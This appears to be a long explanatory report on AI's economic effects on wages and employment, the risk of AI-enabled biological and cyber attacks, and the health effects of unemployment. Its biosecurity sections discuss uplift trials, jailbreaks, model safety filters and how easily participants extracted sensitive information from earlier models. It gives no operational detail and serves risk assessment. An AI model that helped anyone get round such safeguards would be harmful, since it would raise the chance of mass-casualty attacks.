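Smith's secretary does well because Marc's time is so valuable. In the insurance example, computer time would have to be expensive in the same way. If an hour cost $1,000, the AI would settle a claim for $10, and the same person could earn $50 an hour. That price would make sense if the hour of computer time could instead be used to design a valuable drug. An article on the economics website Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who keeps the cases that need human judgment because the computing power they would require could instead diagnose thousands of other scans.

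The dispute is therefore largely about how scarce computing power will be. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18. By those figures, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, which suggests that computing power could stay scarce for a while. But the computer estimate dates from 2023, and software does not need to imitate a brain to settle an insurance claim. Carlini also wrote in 2025 that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. A fall of that size would cut the cost of the claims worker from $50 an hour to 50 cents.

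### Restrepo's more hopeful result

Pascual Restrepo, one of the two economists behind the task model, has analyzed a whole economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and the supply of compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which an economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to increase for the economy to grow. His possible examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the work of academic economists.

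AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. A worker's wage then equals the value of the compute she saves, which Restrepo writes as W = A × CEU. A is what one unit of compute adds to output, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the compute needed to do her most demanding work. For the claims worker, A is $10 an hour and CEU is a twentieth of an hour, which again gives 50 cents. Supplementary work left to people pays less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

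Wages in this economy stop rising while output keeps growing, so labor's share of income falls toward zero and the owners of compute receive nearly all of it. Yet Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before, so in an efficient economy they must earn at least that much outside the zone.

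This seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, in whose model wages fall by almost two thirds from their starting level. The results differ because Restrepo's economy runs on human skill alone before AGI, so people who move to the zone leave behind nothing they need, whereas Korinek and Suh's workers already depend on machines at the start. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production also needs other limited resources, because people in the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for them. He thinks the harm would be limited, since AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy.

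Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, thinks scarce resources will eventually push wages down. He uses a standard formula for output, Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A here is the level of technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. With illustrative exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, wages fall by 84% if AI systems that can do any job multiply the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes. If investors also build 100 times as many factories and roads, wages still fall by 37%, because land has not grown. Technology would have to become about 58% more productive to return wages to their original level.

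He expects it could do so for many years, since AI would also speed up invention, but not forever. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

Korinek and Suh get a similar result in their mildest scenario. When they add a fixed resource that accounts for 10% of production, wages peak after about 10 years and reach the floor after about 25, even though machines never take over every task. Since every real economy needs land and energy, Restrepo's guarantee is hard to rely on. His model is more useful for showing how wages would fall. If a shortage of compute limits automation, workers move gradually to other tasks and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only software limits automation,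 a worker's pay can drop overnight when a program becomes able to do her last remaining task.

### Slow adoption, physical work and the human touch

Economists often reply that this will take a long time. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some pointed out that decades passed between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the productivity gains that followed. Power plants and data centers also take years to build. Delay would help workers in Korinek and Suh's model, because investment could catch up with automation. They find that deliberately slowing AGI could raise wages considerably, though it would sacrifice a growing share of output. But delay does not prevent the collapse in wages if machines eventually do everything, and firms can adopt AI more easily than they could adopt electric motors, since an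 insurer, for example, can use AI to settle claims without rebuilding its offices.

Physical jobs may be safer. The "powerful AI" that Amodei describes has no body, although it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control machines for any physical job. If that takes another 20 years, hospitals will still need nurses and builders will still need electricians in the meantime. Some office workers could retrain for these jobs, and the new wealth might increase demand for that work. But if tens of millions of them tried at once, they would compete with one another and with the people already in those trades, and pay could fall there too.

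People may also prefer to deal with other people. Korinek and Suh use "nostalgic jobs" to mean work that a society reserves for humans even when machines could do it, such as that of priests and judges. With enough of these jobs, labor stays scarce and wages keep rising even when full automation is technically possible. But about 165 million Americans work, judging by the figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and very few are priests or judges. For there to be enough of these jobs, the preference would have to extend to much more ordinary work, such as waiting on tables or caring for the old.

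Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is so strong. He imagines an AI therapist as skilled as the best in the world and available at any hour, and asks whether patients would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Some people would surely keep a human therapist, but many cannot afford one even now.

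A last objection is that mass job loss would be self-limiting, because firms need customers and unemployed people buy less. But the lost sales give no single firm a reason to keep its staff. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 clerks at $50,000 a year, and they spend 2% of their pay on its policies. If it replaces them all, it saves $50 million in wages and loses at most $1 million in sales. Every other firm faces the same calculation, which makes this a clear case of structural harm.

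Total spending doesn't have to fall either. In Restrepo's model, output keeps growing as labor's share of income vanishes, because the owners of compute receive the income and can spend it on themselves or on more data centers. If they saved the money and nobody borrowed it, there could be a severe recession, which would put still more people out of work. Falling demand might force a government to act sooner, for example by handing out money, but it would not bring the old jobs back.

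### The US labor market in late 2026

No such collapse was visible by the end of 2026. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of unemployed people had fallen from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

Unemployment figures can miss displaced workers, because someone who stops looking for a job no longer counts as unemployed. But the share of people with a job, 59.3%, had also changed little since January. Only 328,000 people outside the labor force said they had stopped looking because there were no jobs for them, 120,000 fewer than in October.

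Hiring looked weaker. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 86,000. Job growth for the year averaged only 71,000 a month. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that even the recent average of 47,000 was enough to stop unemployment from rising, by most estimates, because net immigration was close to zero. The same hiring would have produced a higher unemployment rate if more people had been arriving to look for work, so the 4.0% unemployment rate is a little less reassuring than it looks.

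Employment figures also cannot be used to test Restrepo's prediction about labor's share of income, because that share could shrink even if everyone still had a job. The US share began to decline gradually around 2000, long before chatbots, so a further decline would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

An effect on one group of workers might not appear in national totals. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such an effect in payroll records from ADP. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

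Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap had been 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

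The employment gap for these young people came from weaker hiring rather than dismissals, since departures fell in exposed occupations as they did elsewhere. The gap was largest in occupations where, judging by records of Claude use, people mostly had AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly used AI as a helper. Starting salaries hardly changed.

Some critics blamed interest rates instead, which started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In their August update, they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and still estimated a decline of about 18% in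 the most exposed jobs. Other critics blamed remote work, which may make firms reluctant to train beginners, but adjusting for that also made little difference to the estimate.

Education is a more serious problem for the study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, along with interest rates and remote work, the decline shrank to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error is wide, and the true figure could be anywhere from a 20% fall to a 10% rise. Something other than AI may be hurting the market for young graduates. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

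The study has other weaknesses. Exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Still, it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously reduce employment most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. The study gives good reason to suspect that AI is closing off some entry-level jobs, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many.

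### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey is the most detailed comparison of what economists and AI specialists expect. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 people with outstanding forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The two expert groups had similar expectations of AI progress, with economists giving a 61% chance that it would be moderate or rapid by 2030 and AI experts giving 62%.

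Even moderate progress meant AI that could finish five-day programming tasks and manage complex business roles. Rapid progress meant AI that could outperform every software engineer and run a company as well as a competent chief executive, along with robots that could do nearly all factory work. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their median forecast was that, if it happened, the proportion of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They expected unemployment of about 6%, lower than after the 2008 financial crisis.

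Ten million jobs is about 6% of current US employment, a very large loss but far from economy-wide. It is also surprisingly small for a world in which machines can run companies and factories, and in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios wages would already have collapsed. Economists may be right that firms will take decades to change, or they may be relying too heavily on precedents that no longer apply. They were unsure enough that their 80% range for labor force participation in 2050 went as low as 45.5%, which the survey converts to about 47 million fewer people in the labor force than at the 2025 rate. They also answered before Claude Mythos Preview came out in the spring.

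Amodei's forecast covers a narrower group and a shorter period. He said in January 2026 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. The closest available measure is employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, which fell 11% in the 43 months to June 2026. To reach a 50% fall by January 2031, it would have to drop another 39 percentage points in 55 months, nearly three times as fast. AI has been improving quickly enough that such an acceleration cannot be ruled out.

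Amodei and the economists disagree less than it seems from their headline numbers. Entry-level office jobs are a small part of all employment, so the United States could lose half of them and still have a participation rate close to what the economists predicted for rapid progress. For the losses to become economy-wide, employment would have to start falling among experienced workers too, and firms would probably have to dismiss people as well as hire fewer. The ADP records showed neither change by June 2026.

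## Whether AI-enabled biological or cyber attacks could cause a catastrophe

A single successful AI-enabled attack could be a catastrophe, whereas economy-wide job loss would take separate decisions by thousands of employers. The chance of a successful attack depends on how many people try and how often an attempt succeeds. The expected harm is that chance multiplied by the harm a successful attack would do.

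Suppose six groups a year make a serious attempt to start a deadly epidemic, and each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing more than 100,000 people. The chance of such an epidemic in any one year is about 0.3%. If AI makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 1.5%. It rises by the same amount if AI doubles the number of groups and makes each attempt two and a half times as likely to succeed. These inputs are invented, and the real ones are very hard to find out because the police know only about the plots they discover.

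AI could change every step in this chain. Someone who would otherwise drop the idea may go ahead if a chatbot makes it look feasible. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task that comes from using AI rather than other available tools, and it raises the chance of success. A skilled team might also use AI to do more damage than any earlier attacker could. But AI may also help defenders, if doctors use it to spot an outbreak sooner or engineers use it to repair software.

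Criminals attempt cyberattacks every day and often succeed, but the attacks rarely kill anyone. Very few people have tried to cause mass death with a pathogen, and most of them have failed. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, also worked on biological weapons without success, despite having money and trained scientists. Biological attacks are still a concern because a single success could kill millions.

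In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin looked at eight weapons technologies that AI might improve and identified biological and cyber weapons as the near-term dangers. AI's contribution to both is mostly software, the possible damage is high, and they are becoming easier to obtain. Martin expects autonomous drones to become a serious danger later, and new kinds of nuclear weapon later still. He describes his ratings of misuse scenarios as initial intuition, so they are only a reason to look at biology and cyber first.

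### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In June 2026 the leaders of several competing AI companies signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Alexandr Wang of Meta. Axios also reported that almost every AI leader it asks privately names a fast-spreading pathogen as the biggest worry, though Axios called the scenario plausible but not likely.

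These people know more than most about what their unreleased models can do, and they seldom agree in public. But they all sell the models they warn about, and their shared worry doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

The best source for probabilities is *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey of economists. The Institute questioned 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities, or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

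The table gives the median expert's answers, except in the right-hand column, which is calculated from them. If the yearly chance is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 1 − (1 − p)^10.

| What the experts assumed | Chance in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular about AI | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
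| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the demanding safeguards in the last row, AI companies would have to keep their best models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Major economies would also have to require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

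The expected harm can't be calculated from the 1.5% yearly chance alone, because 100,000 deaths is only the minimum. The expected loss would be 1,500 lives a year if an epidemic of this kind killed exactly 100,000 people, and 150,000 if a typical one killed 10 million.

Most of the panel did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, before the study came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers would therefore put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. But they may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be a more useful assistant in general than o3 was.

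In a later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, though for a slightly broader event that also counted $1 trillion in damage without mass deaths. The respondents were not the same as in the earlier survey, so it is hard to say whether anyone had changed their mind.

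The middle half of the answers in that survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, so reasonably well-informed respondents differed by a factor of 200. The definition of "human-caused" also covers accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, so the chance of a deliberate attack must be lower than 0.3%. Parry and colleagues did not ask their panel to separate accidents from attacks.

### Trials with novices

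Whether AI justifies a fivefold increase in the forecast depends largely on uplift, which researchers can measure. At the end of 2024 there was little evidence about it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods. Most public trials had tested planning on paper, and the few in real laboratories involved ten people at most.

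The largest laboratory trial so far took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and let the other half also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

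Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected AI to make a large difference. The median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 27% would complete them with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit, but they make a fivefold uplift for beginners with those models very unlikely. People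 with AI also got further on average, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

After hearing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% a year, or from about 3% to 2% over ten years. Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would estimate if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Under that hypothetical result, the median rose to 0.7% a year.

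So a fivefold uplift for novices would only slightly more than double the forecast. If AI changed nothing else, that would fit with about a third of the risk coming from people like the trial's participants and the rest from trained biologists, states and accidents, since making a third of the risk five times as large multiplies the total by about 2.3. This reading is rough, because an AI that helped novices so much would surely help others too.

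The reason the novices failed is disputed. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text conveys badly. In support of this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, even on a planning step that needed no manual skill. Many people who seemed to have failed at the lab work had started from a bad plan. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

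AI helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little experience in biology questions from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

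Both trials used models from about the same period, so better models do not explain the difference in their results. A beginner with AI can answer questions about a virus much more easily than produce the virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this evidence, draws the same distinction and adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and recognize bad answers.

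### Trained biologists and newer models

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of newer models with people who had more training. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recreating a known virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any of which would make it fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but no one wrote a complete procedure.

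In a second trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. The model elaborated on bad ideas without challenging them. Experts who separately questioned the model found that it saved them a lot of time, but most thought a would-be attacker would still need substantial expertise from elsewhere.

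These groups are small, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The test could also underestimate the risk of a real plot, because a written plan with four fatal errors fails, while an attacker with enough time could notice the failures and go back to the model for help with each. It could overestimate the risk too, because even a perfect plan would leave all the practical work to do.

Anthropic has become more worried since then. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The card also stated, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

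The June and September statements are easy to reconcile, because a model can speed up a team that includes experts long before it can replace those experts. Help to such a team may be the more urgent concern for the risk estimate, since the team starts with a much better chance of success than a novice does.

MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence, points out that Anthropic's September judgment rests mostly on human testers, who found that the model fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Such evidence is slow to collect and depends on who the testers are. Researchers have not yet run a large laboratory trial with experts. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for pilots of such trials now, and for trials of some kind every six months. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate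 or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

### Cyberattacks in money and in lives

Cybercrime is already expensive, but estimates of its cost differ enormously. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, much of it from frauds such as fake investments rather than computer break-ins. Many victims never file a complaint, and most of those who do are American, so the worldwide figure must be higher. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures predicted a worldwide cost of $10.5 trillion for 2025, counting lost productivity and damaged reputations as well as stolen money. That would be nearly a tenth of the world's annual output, which is hard to believe.

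Whatever the true total, it is the sum of millions of separate crimes. A systemic attack would instead hit many organizations at once through one piece of malicious software or one failure. The nearest precedent is NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and shut down shipping terminals and factories. The US government estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

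The insurance market Lloyd's of London modeled a much larger attack in a 2023 scenario, in which attackers disrupt a major financial payments system and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion over five years. The losses ranged from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most severe. The central figure is 350 times the damage from NotPetya and far above the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm, but only the most severe version exceeds the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković had in mind. The scenario shows how much such an attack could cost, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could carry one out.

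Very few deaths from cyberattacks are on record. In 2020, ransomware disabled a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and a woman died after an ambulance had to take her to a more distant one. Prosecutors could not establish that the delay killed her. After a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust named a long wait for a test result among the factors in a patient's death. The health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

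Such deaths are easy to miss, because a patient who dies a little sooner during an attack looks much like any other. Even so, no publicly known cyberattack has come close to a catastrophic death toll. The 100,000 deaths in the epidemic forecasts are about 1,500 times the higher Medicare estimate, which covers six years. To kill on that scale, attackers would probably have to cut off power or water across a large region and keep engineers from restoring it for weeks. Warring states might want to do that, but criminals generally wouldn't, because they want victims who can pay.

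AI has clearly made some of the skills needed for these attacks easier to obtain. On CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit real software flaws, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at such work, but far better than Claude Opus 4.8. By September, it rated Mythos 5.1 at least as highly as Mythos 5. OpenAI reached a similar view of its Astra model that month, when it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity.

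Most of these results come from the developers themselves. Tests of finding and exploiting flaws also cover only part of what it would take to cause a national blackout. The attackers would need to understand the equipment in many different power stations and strike before the operators could react. AI might help most with these tasks. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that one motivated person with AI could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money. If so, attacking hundreds of targets at once would no longer require a state's resources.

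The evidence supports a fairly high chance of large financial losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks and a much lower chance of mass death. Martin imagines a virus that spreads through banks, shops and hospitals run by connected AI systems, leaving tens of millions of people without access to their money. That would be a catastrophe by most definitions, but he gives it as an illustration. He expects societies to become this fragile only after they hand much more of their infrastructure to AI.

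### Few people want mass death

Critics of these risk estimates often begin by arguing that few people have a motive to carry out a biological attack. Terrorists usually have political aims, and an uncontrollable disease would not serve those aims and would infect their own supporters too. People with the skill to make a pathogen also tend to have careers and colleagues to lose. This lack of motive may be a large part of why biological attacks have been so rare.

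Amodei replies in his January 2026 essay that AI could give people the ability without the career. A disturbed person who would never have finished a virology degree might get help from an AI that knows as much as a virologist. If one adult in 10 million wanted to kill indiscriminately, there would be several hundred such people worldwide. Most would never act, but the estimate at the start of this section needed only six attempts a year.

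There is a little evidence about how people use the models. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, described a report Anthropic published in September 2026 on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported bioweapons. Five is a tiny number among all of Claude's users, and worrying research does not prove that anyone planned an attack. Anthropic can also count only the cases it notices on its own models. Still, the users in these cases were scientists, which fits the view that trained people deserve more attention than novices.

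### Practical skill as a barrier

Aum Shinrikyo's failure and the 2025 trial both suggest that knowing what to do is not enough. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argues that people rely on this too much as a safeguard. The paper divides tacit knowledge by how long it takes to learn. Hands-on techniques take days or weeks, while the judgment to diagnose a problem that no manual describes takes years. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone, so the easier skills are common.

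The trial gives them some support. Nine of its 153 participants completed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, and five of those nine had no AI either. However, the organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that any participant could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

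Skill may also matter less as machines take over laboratory work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes automated laboratories that customers can use remotely without years of hands-on training. The companies that run these laboratories would also have a chance to stop an attacker, because they can check what customers order. For now, the practical barrier still seems real for beginners, but much lower for patient people with a biology degree.

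### Defenders use AI too

AI is at least as useful for repairing software as for breaking into it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the models have helped these organizations secure critical software. Defenders who own the code can search all of it and repair the flaws they find. If defenders get the strongest models first and act quickly, AI could make a systemic attack less likely than it was before.

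Defenders' main difficulty is acting quickly. A software company may fix a flaw in a day, but a small hospital or water utility may not install the patch for months. During that time, an attacker can use AI to work out what flaw the patch fixes. Defenders' gains will therefore be uneven, and a systemic attack would target the systems that are slow to update.

Defenders are in a worse position against biological attacks than against cyber attacks, because vaccines take longer to deploy than software patches. AI can help to design a vaccine, but companies still have to test and manufacture it, and health workers have to give it to millions of people while the disease spreads. Better detection and stocks of protective equipment would reduce the harm from an attack even if nobody could prevent it, though governments have to pay for them in advance.

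### Restricting access

Developers can also keep dangerous abilities away from most users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company currently sells the same underlying model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable, has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organizations can apply for Claude Mythos, which has fewer. When the first version of Fable came out in June 2026, it passed some questions to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions.

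These filters block many innocent people. An automatic filter may flag a student who asks how a virus enters a cell as an attacker. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August, Anthropic cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have been sensible, but it also shows how much useful research a cautious filter can obstruct, which gives developers a reason to loosen it.

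It is uncertain how well such filters stop a determined attacker. The trial by Zhang and colleagues used 2025 models with weaker safeguards, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of them. By September 2026, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), from the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, notes that quite a few scientists consider the present measures sufficient.

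Filters don't help if an attacker can download a capable model and run it privately. Axios calls this the weak point of access limits, because anyone can adapt an open model beyond regulators' reach, and these models are improving rapidly. Restrictions on the leading models would then delay the danger only until open models catch up, though the delay would be useful if governments used it to prepare.

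*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests controls on AI based on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. States would track advanced AI chips, guard the files containing the most capable models against theft, and press companies to block misuse, much as DNA suppliers can refuse orders for known pathogens. None of these controls would recall a model already released for download.

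The forecast that safeguards would lower the yearly risk to 0.4% assumed that models would be closed and that the law would require DNA orders to be screened. Gounder, a physician, argues that the United States still has gaps in its rules on AI safety and DNA screening. If open models also became good enough to help half of non-experts make a virus, neither assumption would hold, and the experts' estimate without those safeguards, 1.25% a year, would be more relevant.

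## How much harm unemployment does to those who suffer it

People who rank job loss among the worst dangers of AI have to show how much it harms those who lose their work. An essay posted on two forums about AI risk argues that mass unemployment would kill millions of them and cause more deaths than most AI catastrophes or wars. The essay concludes that mass unemployment deserves as much attention as sudden disasters.

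The argument depends on one claim, that each extra percentage point of unemployment raises a country's death rate by about 2%, which in the United States means some 40,000 more deaths a year. The essay projects more than a million American deaths a year if unemployment stayed above 20%, and perhaps 100 million worldwide if global unemployment stayed above 30% for several years.

### Where the 2% figure comes from

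The number comes from Harvey Brenner, a researcher who presented it to the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress in the 1970s. He compared national unemployment and death rates from about 1940 to the early 1970s and estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment led to about 37,000 deaths, or 1.9% of annual deaths at that time. His model spread the effect over six years, so the toll would reach 37,000 a year only if unemployment stayed high.

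This method has a serious weakness, because many things changed in the United States over those three decades. Unemployment fell steeply in the early 1940s as the country armed for war, and death rates then fell as antibiotics came into use. In a comparison of the two national series, the effect of penicillin can easily look like an effect of employment. Critics responded quickly, including Cohen and Felson (1979) in *On estimating the social costs of national economic policy*. In 1981, three British economists reran Brenner's analysis of England and Wales and found that the link did not hold when they changed the years covered.

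The essay also cites a 2004 study of Swedish twins, which compared individuals instead of whole countries. *Losing life and livelihood* (Roelfs, Shor and colleagues, 2011), a review of such research, puts the twin study's average result at a 44% higher risk of death for people who had been unemployed. This implies far fewer deaths than Brenner's figure does.

One percentage point of the US labor force is about 1.7 million people. Roughly 0.4% of Americans of working age die each year, so about 6,800 of those 1.7 million would die within a year anyway. A 44% increase in their death rate would add about 3,000 deaths. For the number of added deaths to reach 40,000, losing a job would have to make a person nearly seven times as likely to die, or a rise in unemployment would have to kill tens of thousands of people who had not lost their jobs. Studies of individuals support neither possibility.

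### What happens to people who lose their jobs

Even so, losing a job can shorten a person's life. The best-known American evidence comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), in which Sullivan and von Wachter followed men in Pennsylvania who had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his old firm's workforce in the following year was at least 30% below its peak. They matched earnings records to national death records up to 2006.

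In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect shrank quickly, but 20 years later their yearly risk of dying was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement age had little or no increase.

The difference looks smaller in absolute terms. Displaced men died at a rate of 7.6 per 1,000 each year between 1987 and 2006, compared with 6.3 per 1,000 for other men, before any adjustment for differences between the two groups. Most of the men were still fairly young, so their risk of dying was low and stayed low even after a large percentage increase.

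Studies of job loss and mortality have to account for selection. A man may lose his job because he drinks heavily or is already ill, and he might have died early even if he had kept it. Sullivan and von Wachter looked at mass layoffs because a steel mill that sheds a third of its workers has to let healthy men go too. They also compared whole firms, counting deaths among both the men who stayed and those who left, so the result could not depend on whom the managers picked. Mortality still rose at the firms with mass layoffs, so losing the job probably caused most of the increase.

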